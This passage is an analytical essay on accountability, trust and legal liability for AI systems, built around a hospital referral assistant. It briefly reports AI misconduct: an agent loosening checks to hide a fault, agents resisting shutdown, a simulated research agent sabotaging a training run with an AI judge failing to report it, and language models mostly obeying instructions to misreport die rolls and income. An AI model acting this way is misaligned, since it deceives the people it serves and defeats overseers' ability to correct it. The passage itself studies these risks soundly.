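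Repair is easier to separate from answerability. In The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust*, the computer scientist Michael Winikoff argues that trusting autonomous systems requires recourse, a way for people to obtain compensation. No system is perfect, he says, and recourse lets people trust one that will sometimes fail. He worries that lawsuits would set individuals against multinational companies, and suggests an insurance scheme modelled on New Zealand's approach to accident compensation, under which injured people can receive money without anyone having to answer for what happened. He admits that his prerequisites for trust, which include explanations, are educated guesses, because nobody had yet run experiments to test them.

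Recourse also reduces the loss from an error without changing how likely the error is. Suppose each use of an AI system brings a benefit worth £10, but one use in a hundred causes a loss of £2,000. The expected loss is £20 per use, so a sensible person would refuse to use it. If compensation covers £1,500 of each loss, the expected loss falls to £5 and the same person should accept. Recourse can thus justify taking a risk without giving anyone a better reason to believe that the system will work. It does less where money cannot undo the harm, as when a cancer spreads during a six-week delay.

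Answerability can also do damage. March and Olsen, political scientists cited by Cranefield and Oren, noted that people who expect to be called to account become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. A clinician who must answer for every missed urgent case, but not for a longer queue, may mark too many letters as urgent. Patients who really are urgent would then wait longer.

### An agent with nothing to lose

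DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry is that an agent, unlike a scientist, has no career to lose and so lacks that motive for care. The consequences of an agent's actions fall on the people and organisations around it. Engineers may retrain or shut down an agent that has caused harm, but he regards this as repairing equipment, not holding anyone to account.

He uses the asymmetry to separate three things that people often treat as one:

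- **Alignment** is training that makes a model more likely to behave well.
- **Accountability** makes a person's future depend on what that person does now.
- **Liability** gives an organisation a reason to prevent harm and to pay for it.

A model can be well aligned without being accountable, and a company's liability may have no effect on the model at the moment it acts.

DeBardeleben argues that a capable agent can predict the consequences of its actions but does not bear them. If its task rewards finishing the run, the agent in his simulation example may loosen the checks even though it foresees that doing so will hide a fault. Developers could try to give future agents something to lose, but an agent that wanted to protect its position might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

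A better objection is that nobody demands accountability from an autopilot or a medical device. Society holds the manufacturer and the operator responsible, and could do the same with AI. He accepts much of this and says his own argument depends on it. But a company's liability protects people before harm occurs only if it leads the company to control what the agent can do. The company might, for instance, give the agent narrow permissions and require a separate reviewer to approve any action that would be hard to undo.

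The reviewer also has to be really independent. DeBardeleben describes a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record but did not report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection.

How much the asymmetry matters depends on how far people are careful because they fear consequences. He concedes that the pressure on people is often weak and sometimes unfair. If most clinicians read letters carefully because they want patients to get well, removing the threat of punishment would change little, and an agent with equally good dispositions might not need a threat either. The asymmetry is most serious where good behaviour depends on deterrence and nobody has built controls to replace it.

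### Honesty when a machine does the reporting

The argument also assumes that people take less care when responsibility is unclear. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on a related question, whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one US cent per point reported. Anyone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, whatever the die had shown.

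In one experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves and the others had to instruct a simple program to report for them. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The instructions took one of three forms. Some participants stated which number the program should report for each roll. Others chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples for the program to learn from. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The two experiments had very similar results.

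| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the results themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Nobody using the dial had to state a lie. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. The same could happen in a hospital, where a manager would hesitate to write "treat some urgent letters as routine" but might readily ask the integrator for a setting that clears the backlog faster.

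The dial makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, and moving it one notch from full accuracy counted as partial cheating. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers the program reported. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half of participants using the dial cheated as much as possible.

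Later experiments used written instructions and compared human agents with language models. In the die-roll task, 390 participants wrote instructions for both, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The results showed no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a second task, participants had to declare income subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare slightly less of the income than humans, 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

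The agents differed much more. When the instructions asked for full cheating, people and GPT-4 obeyed at these rates:

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly obeyed. Warnings reduced the cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, and a general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. All four models are old as of December 2026, so we can infer little from these rates about how current models would behave. This doesn't affect the results for the dial, because the program behind it was a simple algorithm and the participant made the dishonest choice.

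The human agents who refused instructions to cheat gave up a bonus, even though nobody had threatened to punish them for obeying. Something other than fear of consequences restrained them, which weakens the suggestion that accountability is the main thing lost when a machine replaces a person. If the machines had also refused, whether for their own reasons or because of their training, much of the difference between them and the human agents would have disappeared.

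These experiments give a reason to expect worse conduct where a person can get a dishonest result from a system without having to ask for it. They varied how easily participants could avoid stating what they wanted. The results support only a limited claim about diffused responsibility, because each participant alone chose the instruction and kept the money. No version required participants to justify their instructions to anyone, so they do not establish that making people answerable would restore honesty.

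People may behave better or worse when they delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people choosing a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick agents who gave little away. Whether the agent is a machine may therefore matter less than what the task rewards and how plainly people must state their wishes.

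### Trusting the institutions

The second premise, that it must be settled and discoverable who answers for the system, seems to require too much of ordinary people. Most airline passengers cannot name the company that made their plane's engines. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public trust in AI works similarly. Members of the public mostly do not choose the AI they are subject to, may not know when they encounter it, and could not assess every system even if they did. They can only trust or distrust what Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution", the wider system that makes and enforces rules for AI companies.

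They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to argue that such an institution needs shared signs of trustworthiness, as a white coat in a hospital signals a doctor. It also needs norms that people can see being enforced, and officials with enough power to enforce them. Documentation about an AI system is therefore useful mainly to expert auditors. Explaining the system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it would imply that each person has to judge the system alone. People need to know that someone with the necessary skill, resources and authority is examining AI systems and can act on the findings.

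If this is right, the patient could have justified trust in the referral assistant without having heard of the integrator. The premise is then false if "discoverable" means that the patient must be able to find out who answers. But the regulator must be able to find out, because it cannot order a retest or impose a fine without knowing which company controls the model and which one decided to release the update. Knowles and Richards have in effect moved the demand for answerability from the patient to a body acting on the patient's behalf.

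The premise holds in a weaker form, in which justified trust requires that the person who trusts either can find out who answers for the system or has good reason to think that a competent body can find out and will act. That body must be answerable too. Knowles and Richards note that people trust an institution more when checks and balances limit its power than when they must rely on the benevolence of powerful officials.

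Their account also concerns what would make the public trust AI, which is not quite the same as what would justify that trust. They recommend that regulators and companies publicise the withdrawal of harmful systems. But a regulator that withdrew one notorious product each year, publicised it widely, and inspected nothing else might win a lot of trust without deserving it. To judge whether enforcement justifies trust, we would need to know how many systems the regulator examines and how often it misses a harmful one.

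### The most visible person

When nobody has settled who is answerable, people tend to blame the nearest person and may also trust that person less. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human adviser worked with an AI system. Seeing errors affected participants' trust in the adviser but did not significantly change their trust in the AI. The paper warns that experts may bear an unfair burden of accountability when people and AI share the work of finding and correcting errors. Kneer and Loi found a similar tendency to blame those who supervise AI.

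This matters for patients as well as clinicians. In *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper on medical AI, Beger (2025) says that patients take comfort in knowing that someone will answer for a decision. That comfort would be misleading in the referral case, because a clinician who sincerely offers to answer for the delay still cannot prevent the next error.

Lewis, Marsh and Pitt, three computer scientists, argue that companies also exploit the confusion about who answers for AI. They distinguish AI as a technology from "AI" as a speech act, a phrase people use to affect others. For example, a call-centre company proposed to monitor staff at home through webcams linked to an "artificial intelligence system". Lewis, Marsh and Pitt describe the technology as pattern recognition and rule checking, which people would call mindless if a human did it. Calling it intelligent makes the surveillance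 seem to come from something other than the managers who ordered it.

Bryson worried that the label "trustworthy AI" helps companies escape liability. Lewis and colleagues argue that it also implies that people ought to trust the product and are at fault if they do not. If a self-driving car crashes, its maker can say that the driver should have been paying attention. The company then benefits from trust while its users take the blame. Lewis and colleagues see the same evasion in the British school exam results of 2020, when many people said that an algorithm had got students' grades wrong. The algorithm almost certainly did what its designers had specified, and the responsibility was theirs.

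Their article is a polemic and assumes more deliberate deceit than its examples prove, but it identifies a contradiction that anyone can check for. Suppose the integrator advertises the referral assistant as trustworthy, while its licence requires a clinician to check every suggestion and accept responsibility for any mistake. The hospital is then told both to trust the assistant and not to trust it. Lewis and colleagues do not object to all trust in machines, and point out that people trust guide dogs. They want those affected by a system to be told what it does, how and why, and for now they want people to give that explanation.

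### Assigning answerability by decision

Complexity does not by itself prevent anyone from taking responsibility, although the third premise attributes the loss of answerability to growth. An airline can answer to a passenger for a lost suitcase even if contractors at three airports handled it. It only has to accept the passenger's claim and have a way to pursue the matter with the contractors, and it can do both without knowing in advance which of them will lose a suitcase. The hospital could make the same promise to its patients about the referral assistant.

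Kiener's account makes the premise look even weaker, because it implies that a larger ecosystem contains more answerable people. But agreement about who answers first and who has to help may become rarer.

Such agreements become harder to reach as the number of organisations grows. If every pair of organisations in an ecosystem must agree who answers for the effects of their joint work, *n* organisations need n(n − 1)/2 agreements. They need only n − 1 if one organisation answers to the public and each of the others answers to it.

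| Organisations | An agreement between every pair | One organisation answers for all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 66 | 11 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 |

Real ecosystems need fewer agreements than the middle column suggests, since many of their members never deal with each other. The comparison still supports the objection, because the difficulty grows much faster when members settle responsibility through separate bargains than when somebody decides who will answer to the outside world.

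A decision of this kind can fail in two ways. First, the person or organisation given the role may be unable to perform it. For example, a hospital policy may make the clinician answerable for every referral, even though the clinician can neither obtain the developer's records nor change the model. The policy tells the patient who is answerable but gives no reason to think that competent people stand behind the assistant.

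There may also be nobody to make the decision. Besides the agent that outlives its owner, Leibo and colleagues describe agents whose owners hide their control behind anonymous shell companies and decentralised networks. They warn that if such agents spread through the economy, much activity could have no responsible entity behind it. For most products, though, companies could accept responsibility but have not agreed to. The premise therefore describes a tendency that people can resist rather than an unavoidable effect of size.

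### Answerable without being trustworthy, and the reverse

Answerability is not enough for justified trust, as a hypothetical example shows. A company sells a referral assistant, publishes the name of a director who replies to every complaint, and promptly pays £10,000 for each harmful delay. Its insurer charges 10% more than the expected claims, so covering ten harmful delays a year costs £110,000. Thorough testing would reduce the number of delays to one but would cost £200,000 a year. The company therefore has a financial reason not to test.

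| | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful delays per year | 10 | 1 |
| Insurance, if each delay costs £10,000 | £110,000 | £11,000 |
| Total cost, including testing | £110,000 | £211,000 |
| Insurance, if each delay costs £30,000 | £330,000 | £33,000 |
| Total cost, including testing | £330,000 | £233,000 |

Whether answerability encourages care depends on how much a failure costs the party that could have prevented it. If each delay costs the company £10,000, it saves £101,000 a year by not testing. It gives patients someone to question and pays for repair, but it has no financial motive to take care and no evidence that it does. A patient who knew this would have good reason not to trust the assistant. If each delay costs £30,000, testing is cheaper, but the motive to test disappears if the insurer charges every customer the same premium, however careful they are.

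The opposite case is a dependable tool that nobody answers for. Suppose an anonymous author wrote a small free program that calculates the times of high tide, then abandoned it 20 years ago. Its code has not changed since, and thousands of people have compared its results with official tables. A walker planning an afternoon on the beach has good reason to rely on it. The author's motives no longer matter, because the program works without any further involvement from the author, and the evidence of its accuracy comes from people who had no reason to exaggerate it. Nobody would compensate the walker for an error, but on an ordinary beach the walker would probably only get wet shoes.

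The walker's position would change if any of these details were different. A version that updated itself from an unknown source could go wrong without warning, however good its record. If no official tables existed, the walker would have to take someone's word for the program's accuracy. And if the route crossed sands where the tide can drown people, the walker would want somebody to be checking the program now, in addition to a long list of satisfied users.

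The referral assistant resembles the altered program in all three respects. Its model can change overnight, the patient cannot test it, and a six-week delay in treatment may be impossible to remedy. The patient therefore needs good reason to think that someone who can check and correct the assistant has committed to doing so.

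## What would make a whole ecosystem responsible and worthy of trust

In the referral case, nobody had agreed to check the assistant after a model update, and it was nobody's job to notice this gap. Some theorists call the job of noticing such gaps meta-responsibility. *Responsible innovation ecosystems* (Stahl, 2022) set out what a whole ecosystem would need to count as responsible, and Stahl later built a fuller argument around meta-responsibility.

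### An ecosystem in which someone can say who answers

The argument begins with the claim that bearing responsibility requires awareness, an understanding of one's own situation, rationality, agency, sensitivity to reward and punishment, and the power to change things. It is hard to establish that even an individual person has all of these. A network of companies, programs and regulations almost certainly lacks at least one, so it makes no sense to hold the network itself responsible.

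Stahl also thinks that many harms come from the way the parts of an ecosystem interact, so an investigator who looks at only one programmer or one company will miss them. This creates a difficulty, because the ecosystem best explains these harms but cannot be held responsible for them.

Stahl's solution is to redefine "responsible" for ecosystems. Under his definition, which Herzog and colleagues (including Stahl) adopt, an ecosystem is responsible if it is organised so that people can find out who must answer for what its systems do. Existing responsibilities remain, so a programmer still answers for the quality of the code, and a company for the consequences of using its system as intended.

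His example is software that detects financial fraud. A programmer at a software company has to write sound code, clean the training data and keep to the schedule. The programmer may also be best placed to notice if the software disadvantages people of a particular race. The company has to obey data-protection law, honour its contracts and give the programmer the working conditions to do the job properly. A financial regulator sets requirements, enforces them and answers to the government.

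These duties depend on one another. If the company gives the programmer two weeks and no data to check for bias with, the programmer still has a duty to reduce bias but cannot perform it. If the regulator expects banks to test for bias, while the banks expect the software company to do it, nobody runs the test, even though each duty looks reasonable by itself.

Meta-responsibility is responsibility for the whole set of duties. Whoever has it must make sure that the duties support one another and that somebody can answer for the result. Stahl first applied the idea to research and innovation, where funders and universities face a similar coordination problem.

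Stahl derives three requirements for a responsible ecosystem. One is clear boundaries, because nobody can plan or assess a change to an ecosystem without knowing what belongs to it. Place, technology or membership can define these boundaries. He recommends treating healthcare and transport separately because they raise different concerns.

The ecosystem also needs a shared body of knowledge that its members keep up to date, covering the technology and the ethical and human-rights problems that people could reasonably foresee. Engineers and ethicists have to learn enough of each other's fields to understand both what the technology does and which harms matter.

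Finally, the ecosystem needs governance that can adapt as the technology changes and that works with people's existing duties. This could range from legislation or a dedicated regulator to an ethics officer inside one company. Stahl warns that appointing an ethics officer may lead everyone else to treat ethics as that officer's job.

Business research offered little help with this. In July 2021, Stahl searched a large database of academic literature and found 1,258 publications on "innovation ecosystems", nine of which also mentioned ethics. In Moore's original theory, an ecosystem that fails to satisfy people loses its market and dies. That gives customers some protection, but not the patient in the referral case, who buys nothing from the integrator. Stahl wants ecosystems to consider such outsiders too. He assumes that ecosystem members want to be responsible, and he acknowledges that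 his proposal is conceptual, with no evidence yet that it would work.

### Who within an ecosystem deserves trust

Herzog and colleagues extend the argument to trust. In their view, a trustworthy ecosystem must make clear who within it deserves trust. They think technology can be trustworthy only in a derived sense, so those who deserve trust must be people or organisations. They use "trustworthy ecosystem" as shorthand for one whose members actively support conduct that would justify trust, and do not claim that every member deserves it.

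Their criteria, which come from Rieder and colleagues, have a moral part and an epistemic part (concerned with knowledge). The table applies them to the integrator in the referral case.

| Criterion | What it requires | What the integrator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (moral) | Being honest about one's intentions | Tell the hospital whether it designed the assistant mainly to find urgent cases or to clear the backlog |
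| Responsiveness to trust (moral) | Treating other people's trust as a reason to act | Retest after a model change because patients depend on the result, even if no contract demands it |
| Competence (epistemic) | Being able to do the task | Know how to test whether a new model judges referral letters correctly |
| Knowledge of one's limits (epistemic) | Recognising what one cannot do | Tell the hospital that it has never tested the assistant on letters about children |

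A party can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The developer may be honest and highly competent, but it cannot respond to the trust of a hospital it has never heard of. The clinician may care deeply about patients and still overestimate how many errors anyone can spot in a batch of forty.

The moral criteria matter most in close relationships. Herzog and colleagues describe an obstetric emergency in which a doctor may have to choose between saving the mother and saving the child. The doctor can't know from surgical skill which the mother would want, so the doctor needs to have learned this beforehand and to care about it. Between businesses, or where one side has much more power, Herzog and colleagues would rely more on checks, transparency and representatives. By that standard, the hospital should make test results a higher priority than good will when it deals with the developer.

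They discuss only narrow medical AI, such as a system that identifies tissue during surgery, and perhaps some limited multi-purpose tools. A referral assistant built on a general-purpose model falls at or beyond the edge of that range, which matters most when someone has to decide whether the ecosystem includes the model's developer.

### What Herzog and colleagues propose

Their governance proposals rely on "platforms", which are shared services with their own staff, such as an office that advises every member of the ecosystem on regulation.

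They first want platforms to connect local work with national and European work. A regional platform could learn how its hospitals record and store data, set standards for anonymising it, and share that experience in wider debates. Developers need data from many regions to reduce bias, but each region has to protect its own patients' data first.

Platforms should bring in people from industry, universities and the rest of society, and keep power roughly balanced among them. Outsiders should be able to contact identifiable people.

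Members of the ecosystem could share what they know about ethics and regulation while competing to build products that suit doctors' ideas of good care. Herzog and colleagues cite a survey in which physicians both trusted and deeply distrusted technology companies and wanted regulation. They suggest that an ecosystem could respond by adopting common standards before the law requires them.

Another proposal is a culture of open reporting, in which companies would report their effects on patients' health, the values they pursue, the limits of their competence and perhaps even their business models. Readers could then compare what a company did with what it said it would do.

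An independent ethics board and the member companies would share ethical responsibility. The board would write a common code with the companies' participation, and each company would work out what the code means for its own product and remain accountable for applying it. This adapts a scheme by Morley and colleagues, in which the board also audits the companies. Herzog and colleagues prefer auditors from outside the ecosystem, which seems wise, since people who help a company apply a code are badly placed to judge whether the company has succeeded.

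Platform staff would also give companies practical help, such as studying what patients and doctors mean by a principle like fairness, placing an ethicist in a development team, or helping the team plan and budget for ethical problems. Members should keep questioning their own methods, because a measure of fairness that looks sound now may turn out to be flawed.

### The ecosystem in northern Germany

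Herzog and colleagues compare these proposals with KI-Med, a medical AI ecosystem in northern Germany. It grew out of a consortium called KI-SIGS, which aimed to turn AI research into medical products. The German economics ministry gave the consortium about €11 million, according to *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap* (Herzog and Blank, 2024). The consortium had nine research projects and four platforms, for collaboration, technology, regulation and responsible innovation.

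The case study focuses on the responsible innovation platform, which projects were free to ignore. Its staff worked with development teams on specific problems such as bias and explainability. With one of the nine projects, they drew up a plan that matched ethical problems to actions and resources. They also wrote an introduction to ethical issues and recommended tools that teams could use on their own.

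| Proposal | What KI-Med had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Connect local and wider levels | A clear platform structure with defined responsibilities | Secure funding to maintain it after the consortium |
| Include those affected | Partners from research and industry | Enough members from outside universities, on which the platforms largely depended |
| Balance cooperation and competition | Shared help with ethics | Incentives to use it |
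| Report openly | Regular conferences and project reports | Reporting standards suited to a wide range of readers |
| Distribute ethical responsibility | Values chosen by the project leaders | A common vision developed with the members, and a representative ethics board |
| Give practical support | Trials of all three kinds of help, and research on what AI developers wanted | Planned research on the preferences of patients and doctors, for which there was no money |

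Herzog and colleagues do not assess self-questioning separately, but they say it remains unclear how anyone could keep monitoring an algorithm's ethical performance, or what would induce a company to pay for this. This gap is serious in the referral case, because the trouble began with a change to a product already in use.

They also feared that the ecosystem would fragment as its funding became scattered, and a successor project provides some support for this. *Aufbau einer norddeuschen KI-Med-Kollaborationsplattform*, a project page from Hamburg's technical university (TUHH), describes the skills built up in KI-SIGS and a related project as "decentralized, unsystematized and in need of supplementation". The successor runs from July 2024 to December 2027 and aims to combine those skills into standard services. Its organisers have a reason to stress the problem, though, because they propose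 to solve it.

Two of the three people who assessed KI-Med had worked on it. The Ethical Innovation Hub's *KI-SIGS* lists Christian Herzog and Sabrina Blank as the hub's team for the responsible innovation platform. The hub received €200,000, less than 2% of the consortium's money. The case study cites their work for the platform but declares no conflict of interest.

Herzog and colleagues criticise the platform on many points, so they were hardly promoting it. But they attribute several failures to a lack of resources, and an outside assessor might have asked whether projects would have used a better-resourced platform more. Nobody measured whether patients or doctors ended up with better reasons for trust, or compared KI-Med with an ecosystem that had no such platforms. They also concede that many of their proposals have no empirical basis, that it may be wrong to call a whole ecosystem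 trustworthy, and that it may be impossible to prove that one is.

### The referral case before the update

Each candidate for meta-responsibility in the referral case has a weakness. The developer is the first to know that the model will change, but it doesn't know what every customer does with it. The integrator understands the assistant but has no say over the clinic's timetable or the scheduling agent. The hospital is the best candidate because it can follow a letter through to the appointment, has a duty of care to the patient and can stop using the assistant. However, it has no contract with the developer and may not employ anyone who can test a language model.

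A regional or national health service could fill some of these gaps for many hospitals at once. It could pay for testing, bargain with developers and compare errors across hospitals.

Before the update, the hospital would have had to do at least six things:

1. Define the ecosystem as everything that affects a referral between the letter's arrival and the appointment, including the model.
2. List the jobs this involves, write a name beside each, and look for jobs without a name. Retesting after a model change would have been one.
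3. Give that job to the integrator, and require it to keep using the old version of the model until the new one passes. If the developer doesn't allow this, the integrator could run a stored set of letters through the assistant every night to detect a change.
4. Agree on the test result at which someone must switch the assistant off, and decide who.
5. Reduce the batches to a size that the clinician can actually read, or stop counting the clinician's approval as a safeguard.
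6. Tell patients which person at the hospital will answer for mistakes.

Suppose the integrator had stored 200 urgent letters. An assistant that recognises 99% of urgent letters would miss about two, and one that recognises only 90% would miss about 20. Switching the assistant off after seven misses would almost always catch the worse version and rarely stop the better one. But the update in the referral case affected only certain descriptions of symptoms. If one urgent letter in a hundred contains such a description, the set would include only about two, and the assistant could misjudge both and still pass. Clinicians would have to add letters with unusual wording, and keep adding them as they found new errors, which is what Stahl's shared and updated knowledge would mean in practice.

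A good safety manager might have taken all six steps without having heard of meta-responsibility. The theory is useful mainly because it makes someone responsible for the second step, looking for tasks that nobody has been assigned.

### No holder, or one more hand

Stahl leaves open whether a responsible ecosystem needs someone responsible for the whole. If nobody is, "meta-responsibility" only describes how well the other duties fit together, and nobody has to answer when they don't. If the hospital is responsible for the whole, it takes on another duty that it could neglect, and the integrator could also blame the hospital when something goes wrong.

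The second problem is less serious. An extra duty is worth creating when it covers something that nobody was doing. The hospital's failure to coordinate would not excuse the integrator's failure to test. Someone also has to check that the hospital coordinates properly, but the chain of checks can reasonably end with a regulator that can inspect the hospital's list of jobs and order changes.

A coordinator without power would make matters worse. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews research on why organisations struggle to act responsibly and identifies a lack of power to act as one of four common barriers. If the hospital appointed an "AI responsibility lead" who could not see the integrator's test results or suspend the assistant, that person would be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The role needs a budget, access to records and the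 authority to stop the system.

### Boundaries and thresholds

A clear boundary is difficult to draw around a company that supplies the whole world. Stahl notes that people tend to divide AI ecosystems along national borders because governance often depends on legislation, but the technology is global. The developer in the referral case may belong to thousands of ecosystems at once, and no hospital can govern it.

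The hospital can instead include only the service that the model provides, not the rest of the company. Hospitals already treat electricity this way, keeping generators because they cannot govern the grid. If the developer refuses to announce its updates, the hospital can insist on nightly tests and keep enough staff to read the letters by hand when a test fails. This is workable but expensive, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to pay for it separately because one developer would not send a notice. That is a good argument for hospitals to bargain jointly or for the law to require developers to announce updates.

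Herzog and colleagues also set no thresholds for their criteria and say they cannot. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the integrator and still disagree about whether it deserves trust. If it told its customers about a model change three days late, one assessor might call this untruthful and the other merely slow. It is easier to set thresholds for particular tasks, such as ten days' notice or fewer than seven missed test letters. But a company could meet all of these thresholds without caring about patients, so meeting them is better evidence of competence than of responsiveness to trust.

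Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to trying to secure trust through codes, boards and audits. They argue that trust is a relationship built over time, and that organisations can use these measures to look ethical without giving up any power. People whom institutions have treated badly may have good reason to distrust even a system that complies with every rule. Drawing on African communitarian philosophy, particularly Ubuntu, they want developers to work with communities throughout a system's life.

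KI-Med illustrates their concern, since the research on patients' preferences was among the work that was never done. Still, a good relationship with patients would not have revealed that the model had changed overnight. Involving patients would have mattered more at an earlier stage, when the hospital was deciding whether software should rank them at all and which mistakes would be tolerable.

### Treating the ecosystem as a group agent

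Stahl assumes that an ecosystem cannot itself be responsible. But people routinely hold companies responsible, and a company is also a collection of people, rules and machines. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) offers a way to tell which collections can be responsible.

List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. A collection of people is an agent if nobody can explain its behaviour well without attributing beliefs and goals to the collection itself. Many companies and states are agents in this sense, but the pedestrians in a street are not, and neither are villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because their individual goals explain what happens.

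To be fit to be held responsible, a group agent must also be able to judge its choices morally and act on those judgements, have access to the information it needs to do so, and control which option it takes. A company can meet the first condition through procedures, such as an ethics committee whose conclusions change what the company does.

List illustrates the point with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate. List would hold the company responsible as well as its members, who remain responsible if they knowingly carried out the group's action, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it.

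By these standards, the developer, the integrator, the hospital and the scheduling company are each plausibly group agents, but the four together are not. They have no common goals or joint procedure for making decisions, and their separate aims and contracts explain everything that happened to the patient. List's account therefore supports Stahl's starting point, but for the better reason that the ecosystem lacks the organisation to decide and act as one. A lack of awareness does not distinguish an ecosystem from a company, since a company may lack awareness too.

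The four could organise themselves by setting up a joint body with a decision procedure, access to each member's test records, the power to suspend the assistant and money to compensate patients. Such a body might meet all of List's conditions, and the patient could then hold it responsible instead of only asking it who else is. KI-Med had a steering group and advisory boards, but projects could decline most of its help, and its structure became fragile when the original funding ended.

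List also proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible, and perhaps only if they have enough assets or insurance to pay for harm. He would apply a similar rule to autonomous AI systems, unless legal representatives take full responsibility for what the systems do.

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that demanding moral AI is too onerous, and that a transfer of responsibility is plausible only where independent principles already justify holding the group responsible. The referral case supports his point about transfers. A contract could name the clinician as the assistant's representative, but signing it would give the clinician no control over the model. Naming the hospital would be fairer if it had taken the steps that give it some control.

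A joint body would be excessive for one referral assistant. A hospital coordinator with the power to switch the assistant off should be enough. A joint body makes more sense for a health service that runs dozens of AI products from overlapping suppliers, where one developer's update could affect several products at once.

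## How law places responsibility along the chain

The hospital and the integrator can agree by contract who retests the referral assistant after an update, but the patient is not a party to that contract and usually cannot enforce it. The law can give the patient a claim regardless of what the companies agreed. Legal rules differ mainly in what someone must prove about who did what. These differences affect how likely the patient is to receive any money and which company has a reason to prevent the next delay.

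### What a claimant must prove

Under a fault-based rule such as negligence, the patient has to choose a defendant and prove that it was careless. In a claim against the integrator, the patient has to show that a competent company would have retested the assistant after the update, and that a retest would have caught the error. Most of the evidence is in the integrator's files.

Strict liability makes the defendant's care irrelevant. In its usual form for products, the patient must prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not explain how the defect arose. American courts apply a harsher form to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where the plaintiff need only prove that the activity caused the harm. A no-fault scheme has no defendant. The patient applies to a fund and shows an injury of a kind it covers.

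| Rule | What the patient must prove | What links the payer to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | One party's carelessness caused the injury | It was careless |
| Strict liability for products | A defect in the product caused the injury | It made or supplied the product |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the injury | It carried on the activity |
| No-fault scheme | The scheme covers this kind of injury | Nothing, since a fund pays |

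Under every rule, the patient still has to show that the late appointment made the illness worse, which is difficult if the disease might have spread anyway. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice cases, where the effect of treatment on recovery is often uncertain.

### Who has a reason to take a precaution

Suppose the developer can spend £5,000 on testing an update with referral letters, and the test cuts the chance of a £1,000,000 harm from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from £20,000 to £10,000, so the test saves twice what it costs. If the developer bears the whole loss, it runs the test. If the developer, the integrator, the hospital and the scheduling company each bear a quarter, the developer does not run the test, because it would save only £2,500 by spending £5,000.

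With these figures, the developer runs the test only if it expects to bear more than half of the loss. If victims have difficulty proving their cases, the effect can therefore be the same as dividing the loss. If the law puts the whole loss on the developer but only one victim in four can prove a case, the developer again gains only £2,500 from the test.

Contracts can change either result. When the four share the loss, the other three would gain £7,500 between them from the developer's test, so each could pay the developer £1,000 to run it and everyone would be better off. To make this bargain, they would have to know that the test was possible and be able to check that the developer had run it. Each would also be tempted to let the other two pay.

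A contract can also undo a good liability rule. If the law makes the developer pay but the developer's terms of service require the integrator to reimburse it, the developer has no financial reason to test. The integrator would then want the testing done, but a small company that buys access on standard terms can rarely insist on it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, claims that frontier developers already use business contracts to push liability onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model.

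| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears the whole loss | £20,000 | £15,000 | Yes |
| Four parties bear a quarter each | £5,000 | £7,500 | No |
| The same, but the others pay £3,000 for the test | £5,000 | £4,500 | Yes |
| Developer is liable, but the integrator reimburses it | £0 | £5,000 | No |
| Developer bears the whole loss only if it skipped the test | £20,000 | £5,000 | Yes |
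| A fund pays, and the developer's levy is fixed | The levy | The levy plus £5,000 | No |

The fifth row is a fault rule, which works well here because the court knows all the figures. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A court applying this to a language model would need to estimate what a test costs and how many errors it catches. Strict liability leaves those estimates to the developer, which is better placed to make them.

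But strict liability for the developer alone would give the hospital no reason to make its batches small enough to read. Herbosch adds that AI can benefit people who pay nothing for it. Suppose the referral assistant shortens the queue for everyone. If the integrator must pay for every missed letter but earns nothing for the time saved, the integrator might withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

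### The EU's AI Act

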